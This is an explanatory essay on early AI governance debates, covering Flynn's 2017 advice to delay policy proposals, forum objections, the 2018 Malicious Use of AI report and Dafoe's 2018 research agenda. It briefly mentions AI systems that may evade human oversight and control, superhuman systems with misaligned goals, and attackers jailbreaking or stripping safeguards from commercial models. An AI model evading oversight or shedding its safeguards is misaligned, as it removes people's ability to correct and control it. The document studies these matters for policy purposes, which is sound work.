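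He did not trust ordinary rules of thumb to settle these questions either. In an endnote, he reports hearing at least minimally plausible arguments that, in the case of AI, openness and market competition might be bad, and invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. He adds that nobody held these positions firmly and that he found them very counter-intuitive. Still, people who are unsure whether a policy would help or harm cannot sensibly campaign for it.

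Ord had warned that specific work done too early might go to waste. Flynn added in the third step, about reversing mistakes, that it could also do lasting damage. People who have lobbied for a law will find it difficult to get the exact opposite passed soon afterwards, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Economists would say that waiting has option value because it keeps choices open until somebody knows more. That value depends on the research producing answers and the choices staying open in the meantime, both of which Flynn largely took for granted.

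The unknown date matters at the fifth step, where Flynn thought there might be a very narrow window in which a "massive, sophisticated mobilization of altruistic talent" would be necessary, depending on how slowly the research went and how soon AI arrived. If the research takes eight years, for example, and transformative AI arrives in thirty, people have twenty-two years to turn the answers into policy. If AI arrives in ten, they have two years, and only those who already hold influential positions can do much. If it arrives in five, the research won't be finished in time.

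Flynn's advice suits the two-year window very well and does little harm in the twenty-two-year one. He did not discuss what would happen if AI arrived before the answers were found. Well-placed people would still be useful, since somebody would have to make decisions on incomplete knowledge, but they would have spent years expecting a clear direction that never came. Anyone still in graduate school, which he also recommended, would have little influence.

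### Who should start at once, and what they could recommend

Flynn thought some people should not wait. He wrote that anyone with a record of disentanglement research should get in touch immediately, even if they were reluctant to leave what they were doing. He also wanted people who knew Mandarin, Chinese politics or China's machine learning community, and experts in international relations, law, quantitative social science and forecasting.

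Managers and administrators were also in demand. The institute alone had to fill four operations posts in the next few months. One reader of his draft noticed that this shortage and the lack of research made each other worse, because the field badly needed new institutions to house the research, but nobody could know which to build until researchers had answered more of the basic questions.

Most other people could not contribute directly in the near term. Flynn advised them to build their skills and networks and to look for positions of influence, above all in the US federal government. Even a small chance of a very important role could be worth pursuing. He intended this advice to be useful across most probable scenarios, and it largely was, since an experienced official is useful under many policies. Its weakness is that gaining that experience takes time.

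In another endnote he listed the recommendations that he thought people could already make to governments:

- fund research on AI safety
- commit to a common good principle, so that advanced AI benefits everyone
- avoid an arms race
- more tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments, in fairly neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the common good

An agency could have acted on the first of these in its next budget, and Bostrom had already named suitable topics to the White House. The others are much less specific. "Avoid an arms race" is good advice whenever AI arrives, but a minister would need to know how. Brundage said in a comment that Flynn printed that people knew arms races were probably bad, but there were many imaginable ways to avoid one and nobody knew which was best.

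Brundage used the joint research project as his example. A big new project would create opportunities for leaks, and it might politicise the subject more than was wise while people were still working out the details. Governments could instead give money or access to hardware to existing developers that allowed inspections, which would have its own advantages and disadvantages. Another of Flynn's readers thought even his short list might be controversial.

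Sharkey, commenting under the essay, was more favourable to joint projects. He thought they were among the few tools that could plausibly prevent, slow or stop an international race, and he had found very little written about them. He therefore thought the idea was better described as a high-priority area for research. Flynn's robust recommendations thus consist of one that an agency could carry out immediately, two goals, and a proposal that needed more work.

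### Objections from the forum

The longest objection came from a reader posting as klevanoff, who agreed with most of the essay but questioned the consensus against acting early. The reader argued that many problems in AI strategy are so tangled that confidence in any recommendation will stay fairly low however long people study them, so more research may not be worth the effort. The reader added that delay also does harm, citing the lives lost before governments introduced sanitary standards.

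klevanoff also argued that other people would fill the gap. China had published a national AI strategy several months earlier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had an AI programme and was hiring, and policymakers had noticed Vladimir Putin's recent remarks on the strategic importance of AI. In this account, which came from someone claiming an inside view of Washington, the choice was never between good policy later and no policy now. If the careful people kept quiet, less careful people would write the policies and gain the reputation and contacts that lead to further influence.

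The most serious problem for Flynn's argument is that it works only as long as everybody waits. He wanted to wait because policies are hard to reverse, but a bad policy that somebody else gets adopted is equally hard to reverse, and the people who held back will have had no say in it.

klevanoff saw a particular advantage in speaking early, since first impressions tend to last. If officials first met advanced AI as a safety problem, they might be slower to see it as a source of military advantage. Brundage had feared that advocates would achieve precisely the opposite. Both could be right, because an adviser chooses what to say but not which part of it an official remembers. A warning that AI could be extraordinarily powerful is also, to the wrong listener, an advertisement.

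Publishing a proposal would also let critics and supporters improve it long before anyone enacted it, since research rarely becomes policy quickly. And people could learn from early mistakes, provided they could undo them, with less harm than if they made the same mistakes later. klevanoff conceded that nobody might know in advance which mistakes were reversible, and suggested that somebody study how early policies constrain later ones. That seems the right response to Flynn's third step. The five policy questions he listed surely differ a good deal in how easily mistakes could be undone. A legislature can change a research budget every year, but can't so easily close a national laboratory.

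*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) later argued more generally against waiting for certainty, on the grounds that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks. Flynn, by contrast, was sure that the danger deserved action and unsure only which action would reduce it. But waiting until "the overall strategic picture is clear" also sets a standard of evidence, and he gave no way to tell when the picture was clear enough.

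Another reader, who summed up the essay as *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin*, doubted that AI policy would ever be disentangled. To this reader, trying to foresee every way a policy could go wrong seemed a bit like trying to foresee every flaw in an AI system's design, although people would be more likely to get a second chance with the policy. It might be better to start with something, watch what happened and adjust. Some areas of policy might also be open to intervention for only a short time, perhaps one to five years, which could run out before the disentangling was finished.

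That last point concerns when chances to shape policy arise, which may be decades before transformative AI exists. For example, a legislature may take up a bill on autonomous vehicles, or an international body may begin to draft a standard. Someone who is confident that transformative AI is fifty years away can still miss a chance that closes in three years, so long timelines justify less patience than they appear to.

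A commenter in the same exchange questioned whether theorists could work out the strategy at all. The commenter argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people learn about such complex organisations mostly from experience. If ten clever effective altruists drew up hypotheses about the medical establishment, the commenter suggested, someone with years in medicine could refute them in minutes. Like Flynn, the commenter wanted people to enter influential institutions, but also wanted them to interact much more with those institutions in the meantime, if necessary on less important issues.

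WillPearson, commenting on the same page as klevanoff, suggested narrow AI as one of the less important issues to work on first. In WillPearson's view, politicians were preparing for narrow AI and the job losses it might bring within twenty years, and they expected general AI later than that. People who cared about general AI could help with narrow AI first, build a reputation, and make clear that this was only "the first battle in a war". The plan is much the same as Brundage's near-term training, except that the trainee would give advice from the start.

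These objections weaken Flynn's advice to keep quiet more than they weaken his career advice. Nearly everyone in the discussion wanted more people with relevant skills in influential positions. They disagreed about what those people should do before the strategy was clear. On that question, the case for acting looks stronger than the case for keeping quiet, at least for measures that a government could later undo.

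### A worked comparison of waiting and acting

How much should the unknown date count in that decision? The following example is this reference's own illustration, with invented values, and comes from neither guide. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before a person's preparation matures. Let *W* be the value of the well-founded advice they could give after preparing, and *E* the net value of advising now, with any harm from bad advice already subtracted. If AI arrives first, the later advice is worth nothing. Waiting wins when

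$$(1-p)\,W > E$$

So *W* must be more than 1/(1 − *p*) times *E*. Later advice has to be worth more than 1.11 times as much as advice now if *p* is 0.10, 1.33 times as much if it is 0.25, and twice as much if it is 0.50. On Dafoe's summary of the 2016 survey, 0.10 fits about ten years of preparation and 0.25 about twenty, while 0.50 would suit someone who expects AI soon. None of these conditions is very demanding. A person who thinks that some years of study would triple the value of their advice should wait even if AI has a 50% chance of arriving first.

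The condition gets harder to meet if *W* shrinks while other people set policy. Suppose *W* starts at 100 and *E* is 60. The table gives the value of waiting, (1 − *p*)*W*, which has to exceed 60.

| Chance that AI arrives first | *W* stays at 100 | *W* falls to 75 | *W* falls to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.10 | 90: wait | 67.5: wait | 54: advise now |
| *p* = 0.25 | 75: wait | 56.3: advise now | 45: advise now |
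| *p* = 0.50 | 50: advise now | 37.5: advise now | 30: advise now |

A loss of 5% a year would bring *W* down to about 60 in ten years. Someone preparing for that long should then advise now even at *p* = 0.10, mainly because other people's decisions would remove 40% of the value, while the chance of early arrival would remove only a tenth of what is left. Even a loss of 1% a year removes about as much value over ten years as a 10% chance that AI arrives first. None of the commenters estimated the yearly loss, but for a reader who accepted the survey's figures, it mattered at least as much as the arrival date.

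The formula also treats waiting and acting as exclusive, which they rarely are. If a person who advises now keeps a share *k* of the ability to give good advice later, waiting wins only when

$$(1-k)(1-p)\,W > E$$

With *W* at 100, *E* at 60 and *p* at 0.10, advising now is better when *k* exceeds one third. Flynn had reason to think *k* could be low, since a bad law or a lost reputation limits what an adviser can do later. The commenters who wanted people to learn by working with institutions had reason to think *k* could be high, perhaps even above 1 if early work taught more than study did.

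Both *E* and *k* vary from one recommendation to the next, so this comparison is better made for each proposal than for a whole career. Advice to fund safety research probably does some good and leaves the adviser free to say something better later, so *E* is positive, *k* is close to 1, and there is no reason to wait, whatever the value of *p*. A national AI laboratory might speed up a race and would be hard to close. If its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, *E* is negative, and an adviser should hold back even if there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive before they are ready.

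## The Malicious Use report of 2018: a short horizon and concrete advice

In September 2017 Flynn had advised most people to hold back their policy proposals until the strategy was clearer. Five months later he co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which urged governments and AI researchers to act immediately. The report covered how people might use AI to harm others, and how to forecast, prevent or limit the damage. It avoided the argument over arrival dates by looking only about five years ahead, to 2023.

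### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 36 listed participants included AI researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, specialists in computer security and drones, and Dafoe, Ord and Cotton-Barratt. On the first day they discussed threats and possible defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and to other experts.

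The report had twenty-six authors from fourteen institutions. Some worked for organisations with no particular interest in advanced AI, such as the security company Endgame and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. But GovAI said that it and the Future of Humanity Institute had "incubated and largely prepared" the report, so the list of institutions makes it look more independent of the Oxford group than it was. The authors also included Amodei and Steinhardt, two of the three researchers Karnofsky had consulted about arrival dates.

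### What the five-year limit covered

Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was "plausible in the next 5 years". They concentrated on machine learning, and included only cases in which a person or organisation used AI, or tampered with someone else's AI, to undermine another's security.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged the possibility of more advanced AI. It cited the 2016 survey on machines that outperform people at every task, but said the consequences were hard to conceptualize and outside its primary scope. It argued that AI would probably be central to many security problems well before it could do everything better than people, just as it was already useful in business though it couldn't do most of anyone's job. An official who accepted this could start work on automated fraud without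 an opinion on whether high-level machine intelligence was ten or eighty years away.

Brundage and colleagues left others to decide how much long-term fears should change current policy. Their choice is easier to defend than the White House committee's argument that such fears should hardly change it.

Brundage and colleagues did not keep strictly to their five-year horizon. In one chapter, they consider a "medium-term" period after it, when attackers and defenders both use AI widely but still need people. In the conclusion, they look further ahead, to powerful systems that an attacker could hack or build and then give new, dangerous goals. They wanted preparation for that to begin "today" as well.

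The requirement that a threat involve an attacker excluded at least as much as the time limit did. It ruled out accidents, mass unemployment, races in which developers neglect safety, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. Brundage and colleagues called the threats from races and escalation "real, important, and urgent", so remoteness was not their reason for excluding them. Some workshop participants thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in a few organisations. The report mentions this view in an appendix but sets the issue aside as a systemic problem.

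### How AI changes threats

The analysis begins with general properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can copy it. Other people can usually reproduce new methods within days or weeks. More attackers can therefore carry out a given kind of attack, repeat it more often, and choose victims who would not previously have been worth the effort.

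In fraud, for example, a criminal who writes a personal message to each victim succeeds more often than one who sends everybody the same crude message, but personal messages take skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, the criminal can send personal messages to many people. Attacks may also become harder to trace, and people may be more willing to carry them out if they never have to see the victim.

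Some threats would be new. AI might do things that people cannot, such as imitate a particular voice convincingly or steer every drone in a large swarm at once. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. For example, a self-driving car may misread a road sign because of small alterations that a human driver would ignore.

All of this reasoning holds for any AI that is cheap, easy to copy and easy to fool, whatever the date. The five-year limit determined which examples Brundage and colleagues could use, and they sorted these into three domains.

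| Domain | Kinds of threat | Who could reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Automated fraud and hacking; attacks on AI systems themselves | Email, cloud and software companies, which can protect many users at once |
| Physical security | Attacks with drones or other robots that need less human control | Manufacturers and distributors; owners of sites that can afford physical defences |
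| Political security | Cheaper surveillance; forged video; targeted propaganda | Media platforms, and developers of tools to authenticate images |

The Malicious Use report expected defences to succeed where a solution was visible, required little new coordination and suited the people who would pay for it. Spam filters meet all three conditions. Protecting people from manipulation would probably be harder than protecting computers from intrusion. Physical defences were expensive and covered few places, so there might be a long period when nobody could fully prevent robot attacks. But one company made about 70% of consumer drones, which gave regulators an obvious place to start.

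### How concrete the advice was

The report makes four high-level recommendations, and they are less concrete than its examples.

| Recommendation | How specific it is |
|---|---|
| Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses | Low: it names no agency or task, though it does warn against rules that hinder research without a matching benefit |
| AI researchers should take the possibility of misuse seriously | Moderate: they should let it influence what they work on and warn the relevant people of foreseeable harm, but there is no threshold for doing so |
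| The field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security | Highest: it gives red teaming as an example |
| More kinds of people should join the discussion | Low: almost any meeting would count |

Red teaming means having people attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. A company could have arranged that within weeks. The fourth recommendation is mostly an invitation for more people to contribute. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, Brundage said that progress would need the expertise of far more people than could fit into a two-day workshop.

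Brundage and colleagues said they wanted to draw attention to promising areas and avoid highly specific proposals that might turn out not to be viable, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) repeated the point in its summary. Flynn had given a similar reason for waiting. Even with the question of arrival dates set aside, and with threats only five years off, twenty-six specialists did not think they knew which laws to recommend, so uncertainty about dates was evidently only part of what made policy advice difficult.

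The report's research priorities contain more specific ideas, mostly as questions. Could manufacturers build chips that would not let anyone copy a trained AI system without first deleting the original? Could somebody monitor the world's computing hardware, as inspectors monitor nuclear material? Does the law on hacking cover a person who deceives an AI system with doctored data? A legislature could have settled the legal question well before 2023. Designing new chips, selling them and getting them widely adopted could easily take longer than five years, so work on them would mainly have been preparation for a later period.

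### Openness and other disagreements

The most sensitive question was whether AI researchers should go on publishing nearly everything. Open publication helps other scientists to check and extend a result, and it gives attackers the same help. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings, as computer security researchers do until a company has repaired a flaw. They listed several possibilities:

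- assessing the risks of certain kinds of research before publication
- letting customers use a system through a central provider without giving them the underlying code
- sharing sensitive results only with organisations that meet agreed standards of security and ethics

They declined to choose among these. They asked whether risk assessment might be premature and, if so, under what conditions it would become appropriate. They also warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Yet a later chapter recommends "experimenting with novel openness models" where appropriate. This is not one of the four, but it is among the recommendations that people "can and should" act on immediately. That looks like a compromise between authors who wanted different things.

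The partner organisations stressed different things. OpenAI listed pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing among its "potential solutions". EFF's short announcement focused on the insecurity of existing computers and did not mention restrictions on publishing.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged "many disagreements" among themselves but did not record who held which view. They expected many of these disagreements to last until there was more evidence from actual attacks and defences, and thought this was no reason to delay precautions. Flynn could sign the report without contradicting his essay because its four recommendations take few resources and are easy to reverse, and he had objected mainly to policies that would be hard to undo.

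### Reception

More than 50 outlets covered the report, by GovAI's count. The short horizon seems to have helped, because journalists could present the dangers as practical. Vanian's *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2018) contrasted them with a *Terminator*-style robot takeover. Simonite's Wired article *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* (2018) called the report an "unpleasant and sometimes lurid laundry list" of malicious uses.

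The main complaint in a blog post, *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), was that the report lists dangers without assessing their risk. Security professionals define risk as probability multiplied by impact, and the report estimates neither. It repeatedly uses the word "plausible" without defining it. This is a serious objection for anyone deciding how to spend a budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that one threat has a 60% chance of causing £10 million of damage and another has a 1% chance of causing £5 billion. The expected losses are £6 million and £50 million, so the less likely threat deserves more attention, but an official who knew only that both were plausible could not tell which to prioritise.

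Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the web security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the report overstated the danger. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, he argued that criminals succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, and that most criminals could not afford long-term investment in AI. He saw no substantial risk or revolution in the digital world because of AI for "the next five years at least", which was a clearer forecast than most of those in the report.

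### The forecasts after 2023

The missing probabilities also make the report's accuracy hard to judge. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and that some might not be technically possible within five years or might never happen. A scenario that did not come true therefore does not count against them. They made firmer claims on a few points.

The technique for forging video arrived early. In late 2017, while the report was still being written, people began posting "deepfakes", videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. Reddit and other sites, including pornographic ones, soon began to crack down on them. The report's scenario, however, was about fake videos of state leaders seeming to make inflammatory remarks, whereas the first deepfakes appeared in forums that clearly labelled them as fictitious.

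AI-assisted cybercrime arrived roughly when Brundage and colleagues expected. In early 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but thought such attacks likely "soon", if they had not already happened. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected AI-assisted attacks within twelve months. By early 2024, according to International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that attackers were using AI, and the National Crime Agency had found criminals developing their own generative AI and selling access to it.

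Those statements came about a year after the five years ended and describe something already under way, so it could have started before or after the deadline. An exact starting date is unlikely to emerge because, as Brundage and colleagues had warned, investigators might not be able to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation. The cyber security centre still expected most of the growth, particularly in ransomware, to come later. On that evidence, Kolochenko's five-year forecast was defensible. But according to Gizmodo, he also expected business as usual for the next decade, which looks wrong. In 2025, Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) found that police were not adequately equipped for a wave of AI-enabled crime, according to BABL AI's *AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication, Warns UK Security Report*.

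The same findings support a less noticed forecast by Brundage and colleagues, who expected developers and regulators to increasingly restrict access to powerful AI but doubted that the restrictions could fully succeed. CETaS found attackers trying to "jailbreak" commercial AI systems (get around their built-in limits), and removing safeguards from models or retraining them for crime. These efforts are evidence that companies have imposed limits and that the limits sometimes fail.

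The physical scenarios were the least accurate. There seems to be no publicly known case like the report's story of an assassin who hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot. One reason may be that attackers had simpler methods. Brundage and colleagues noted that the Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones without any autonomy.

Because the report looked only five years ahead, even this rough check was possible by the mid-2020s, whereas nobody can yet test a forecast for 2060. The report's framework has also stayed relevant longer than its examples. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, now studies how AI could help criminals automate their attempts and reach more targets, two effects much like those the 2018 report predicted.

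The threats that the report excluded have become more prominent too. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Such a system could do harm without any human attacker, so the report's definition of malicious use would have excluded it even if it had been expected by 2023. An official in 2018 could have used the report to justify a red-teaming budget or a review of the hacking laws, but would have needed other sources to decide how much to spend on AI that might escape control in 2025 or in 2095.

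## The 2018 Oxford research agenda

Dafoe wrote a first draft of the Oxford group's research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018, six months after the report on malicious use. He set no time limit on its scope. In about fifty pages, he tried to cover any question in AI governance that might prove pivotal, whether people would need the answer in two years or in sixty.

Dafoe meant the agenda as an introduction for researchers, and warned in the preface that it was long and dense and could feel like a "firehose". Much of it consists of questions, with footnotes citing existing work on them. GovAI said the field was in its infancy and called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to orient researchers in it.

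Safety research, in Dafoe's division of labour, concerns how to build AI systems, and governance research concerns the institutions in which people build and use them. A company might know how to make a system safe and still release it too early because a rival was close behind, which would be a failure of governance. He names four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- dictatorships that nobody can overthrow, because of surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons
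- war between great powers, possibly nuclear
- superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values
- a slow loss of whatever people care about, as competition makes them keep trading it for power and wealth

### The three clusters

Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares the work to building a new city. The technical landscape, which corresponds to the price and strength of steel, covers what AI could do, when, in what order, and how hard it would be to make safe. He wants researchers to work out a "safety production function", or how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, computing power, talent or testing time. Opinions differed widely on the cost of preventing catastrophe. On the most optimistic view, it would add 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system. On a middle view, it would add 10 to 100%. On the most pessimistic, it would cost more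 than the system itself and be like landing on the moon without a test launch. The higher the true figure, the more tempted developers would be to skip the work, and the more governments would have to do in response.

AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of the city's developers, residents and businesses. It covers domestic politics, the international economy and international security. Much of the security part is about how a race between countries might start and how they could avoid or end it. Dafoe sketches four international agencies of increasing strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, the third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology directly, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. He thought the standards agency was "almost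 certainly worth pursuing and feasible", which is about as close as the agenda comes to recommending a policy.

AI ideal governance corresponds to the master plan of the city. Researchers in this cluster would ask what people would build if they could cooperate well enough: which values they share, which institutions could serve those values without becoming tyrannical, and how to describe the benefits so that rivals would want to cooperate. Dafoe acknowledged that this was the least developed of the three clusters, both in his document and in the field.

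### A laboratory with 6 to 24 months

Dafoe opens the agenda by asking readers to suppose that in one year a leading AI laboratory sees that profound progress may be near. It concludes that with a big push it would probably, within 6 to 24 months, develop techniques that give it superhuman abilities in strategic domains. These might include lie detection, cyber operations, persuasion, engineering, and perhaps AI research. For someone reading in August 2018, the laboratory would reach this conclusion in August 2019 and have the techniques between February 2020 and August 2021.

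Just before this, Dafoe put the probability of such radical change within the next decade at only about 10%. If that 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, about 3% would fall in the first three. The probability of the scenario could be higher, because the survey behind the 10% concerned machines that beat people at every task, and a laboratory could become superhuman at hacking or persuasion long before that. Still, Dafoe called the scenario "urgent, though not implausible" and said he was using it to motivate the work, so he was plainly not predicting it.

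Dafoe had used a shorter version before, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of undated slides for a workshop at the NIPS conference. Among the projects in AI politics, he listed a "deployment problem": what to do if somebody made the breakthrough to general AI tomorrow.

The story is useful because it removes the uncertainty about dates, though Dafoe does not spell this out. The people in the laboratory know to within eighteen months when the new abilities will arrive. They still don't know which will come first, how several modest ones might combine into something transformative, how to build the system safely, or which plan for releasing it would be best for the world. Even a perfect forecast of dates would leave these questions open. A laboratory in 2049 would face much the same questions, though people might have worked on them for thirty years by then.

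At a conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe gave another argument for taking the early arrival of AI seriously, using an analogy with war. The most common wars kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but the two world wars account for most deaths in battle. A researcher who wanted to reduce the harm from war would therefore miss most of it by ignoring great-power war as too improbable. Dafoe applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that a 10 to 20% chance of human-level machines within ten or twenty years was more than enough reason to invest a lot of resources in thinking about them.

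*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), another set of slides, draws a parallel with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In Szilard's recollection, which Dafoe quotes, Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions. Dafoe headed the slide "Scientific Conservatism and Policy Conservatism", distinguishing a scientist's reluctance to assert something that is probably false from a policymaker's reluctance to be unprepared for something that may be true.

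Szilard's rule works well when a government faces a single danger and can afford the precautions. It is less useful to a few researchers, because one could argue that nearly every danger in the agenda has a probability of a few percent and would cause enormous harm.

Dafoe also doubted that there would be much warning. He told Wiblin and Harris about Frostbite, an old Atari game that AI systems could barely play between 2013 and the middle of 2015. Anyone who extrapolated from those scores might have expected human-level play between 2050 and 2100, but programs reached and passed it by the end of 2015. In a footnote to the agenda, Dafoe adds that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Dafoe picked these examples because they were surprising, and he acknowledged that progress in other games had been steadier. The examples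 show that a long forecast can prove wrong within months, but not how often this happens. In Boston, Dafoe had hoped for at least a few years' notice of machines that beat people at strategically important tasks, but the laboratory in the story has two years at most.

### Questions whose value depends on timing

Dafoe sets no deadlines for answering his questions. But he remarks in several places that a subject matters more or less depending on when advanced AI arrives, how fast it develops, or which abilities come first. Together, these remarks form something like a guide for people who have a view about timelines.

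| Subject | Dafoe's remark | When work on it is worth most |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which abilities arrive | Much of this work would be unproductive if progress were rapid and broad | Progress is gradual and uneven |
| General AI as a single milestone | More relevant if it comes early and brings many abilities with it | General AI arrives before most narrower transformative systems |
| Domestic and mass politics | Generally less relevant if general AI comes within 10 years | General AI is further off than that |
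| Countries competing to cut taxes and welfare | A risk to examine for "slow scenarios" | Other forms of transformative AI are many decades away |
| The international economy | Most relevant while AI gives no strategic military benefit | Before such a benefit appears |
| International agreements | More likely if AI in the near future will predictably not be transformative | Well before a breakthrough |

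Dafoe put the question of rapid and broad progress first because so much else depended on it. He lists several ways in which it could happen. One is that many tasks may need the same underlying ability, so that whoever achieves it masters them all. Another is that progress may need several inputs at once. He illustrates this in a footnote with the function

$$f(X,Y,Z)=\min(X,Y,Z)$$

in which the scarcest input sets the level of the whole. Suppose that *Y* and *Z* stand for computing power and data, that both have reached 1, and that *X*, a missing idea, is still at 0. Progress is then 0 as well. When somebody has the idea and *X* rises to 1, progress jumps to 1, although computing power and data have not changed. To an outsider the field would have looked stuck until the day it leapt.

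If AI gains its abilities suddenly and all together, there is no point in working out which will come first. Dafoe noted that most mainstream opinion expected otherwise, because technology tends to advance gradually, unevenly and in many places at once. The order could then matter a great deal. For example, the world would probably be safer if AI that gave wise advice arrived before AI that could win a war with a single cyber attack.

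The speed of progress is separate from the arrival date. A sudden leap, whether in 2020 or 2070, would make research on the order in which AI gains abilities equally useless, so someone who is sure that AI is far off would still not know whether the research is worth doing.

The remark about domestic politics is the only one that gives a number of years, and it is too sweeping. Some domestic political subjects do change slowly, such as the effect of inequality on forms of government, but public opinion can change very fast, as Dafoe's own example shows. American intelligence officials knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not significant. Within months, public alarm had changed American technology policy anyway, and the government had founded the research agency now called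 DARPA. A comparable shock over AI could reshape policy well within ten years, so someone with short timelines has good reason to study public opinion even if they study nothing else in domestic politics.

The slow scenarios concern taxation. Dafoe expected AI to favour a few very large companies and reduce workers' share of income. Governments might compete to keep those companies by cutting their taxes, which would leave less to spend on people who had lost their jobs. The worst effects would take decades to appear, and they would matter much less if something more drastic happened first.

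Dafoe argues that security considerations will dominate, or at least heavily shape, international economic ones once AI brings a strategic military benefit. He ties this change to an event rather than a period, so researchers can watch for it without making a forecast. He adds that many findings about economic competition would also apply to military competition, so the research would remain useful.

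International agreements are the only case in which Dafoe's remarks support acting quickly regardless of when transformative AI arrives. Signing is less risky for a country if the other side could gain little by cheating in the next few years, which is more likely while transformative AI is still far off. But Dafoe also thought that agreement was more likely if both sides saw a strong interest in it, and they may not see one until the danger is close. If both points are right, agreements will be safest to sign when governments are least interested in them. He concluded that researchers should start drafting possible agreements "today", which makes sense because a draft would then be ready whenever governments became interested.

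The safety cluster also covers the time developers have to make a system safe after building it. Some people thought that making advanced AI safe would be fairly easy for developers who had two years to work on the finished system, and almost impossible for those who did not. If they are right, an arrangement that gave the leading developer those two years would be extremely valuable whether the system arrived in 2025 or 2095. Dafoe said in Boston that this was one reason people in AI strategy thought so much about races.

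### Using present problems to prepare for later ones

Dafoe thought that many security problems of the next few years, such as autonomous weapons, AI-assisted hacking and online political influence campaigns, looked like "lite" versions of the transformative ones. Governments' solutions to these might later serve as a foundation. In Boston he had said more strongly that long-term issues often looked like near-term ones magnified a hundredfold, and that the near term was often the best place to act on long-term ideas.

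The White House had used the same link between near-term and long-term problems to argue that speculative dangers should hardly influence policy. Dafoe concluded nearly the opposite, that people should decide how to handle present problems partly by considering the effect on later ones, and should set precedents deliberately.

Dafoe argued for building the right principles into institutions early, "when the stakes are relatively low". He thought that the governance problems of 2018 and those of the future overlapped extensively, and would differ mainly in whose interests the institutions had to represent, how far those institutions had to compete militarily or economically, and how much was at stake. His main example was sharing wealth. As he had argued with Bostrom and Flynn, a promise to share is easier to obtain before anyone knows who will end up rich. It is also easier to obtain because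 people care less about money they may receive decades from now, and because someone who already has a hundred billion dollars gains little from another billion.

This part of the agenda comes nearest to solving the problem of the unknown date, because a good precedent is useful whenever AI arrives, as long as it has had time to become established. It assumes, though, that later problems will be larger versions of present ones, and Dafoe's own chapter on safety gives reasons to doubt this. He writes that present systems have accidents because they are "too dumb", while more advanced ones may have them because they are "too clever" and find harmful solutions that nobody intended. He describes how Google stopped its photo software from labelling black people as gorillas by removing "gorilla" and similar categories from the service. That fixed the immediate problem, but he writes that such patches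 will not generalise.

Powerful people are more willing to accept a principle while the stakes are low, but at that stage nobody is sure which principle to propose. Flynn had wanted to hold back most policy proposals because of this uncertainty. When somebody in Boston asked Dafoe what a governing board for AI should look like, he said he had no prescription. He did suggest a written constitution based on the common good, enough transparency for outsiders to check that the organisation followed it, and a peaceful way to replace the leaders. All three are features of good institutions generally, so it seems safe to recommend them early.

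How much people can learn from early attempts depends partly on whether the effects are local or international. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast from the month the agenda came out, Dafoe recommended leaving local problems to local authorities, because different towns would try different rules and everyone could see which worked. But he thought most of AI's side effects were international. Countries have to negotiate a common rule for those, the stakes are much higher, and they can't learn by the same trial and error.

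### The refusal to rank, and the portfolio

Dafoe wrote in the preface that he had deliberately avoided firm claims about which work should come first. He thought there was a vast range of work to do, and that people should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight.

He advised researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected. A question is more likely to be important if it bears directly on an urgent policy decision, or if answering it could reveal a consideration that changes everything else. It is more likely to be tractable if someone can work on it in isolation or reduce it to facts. Questions tend to be neglected when answering them would not bring any one organisation profit or power. He added that perhaps the simplest rule of thumb was to begin with whatever questions most interested the reader and "start furiously working".

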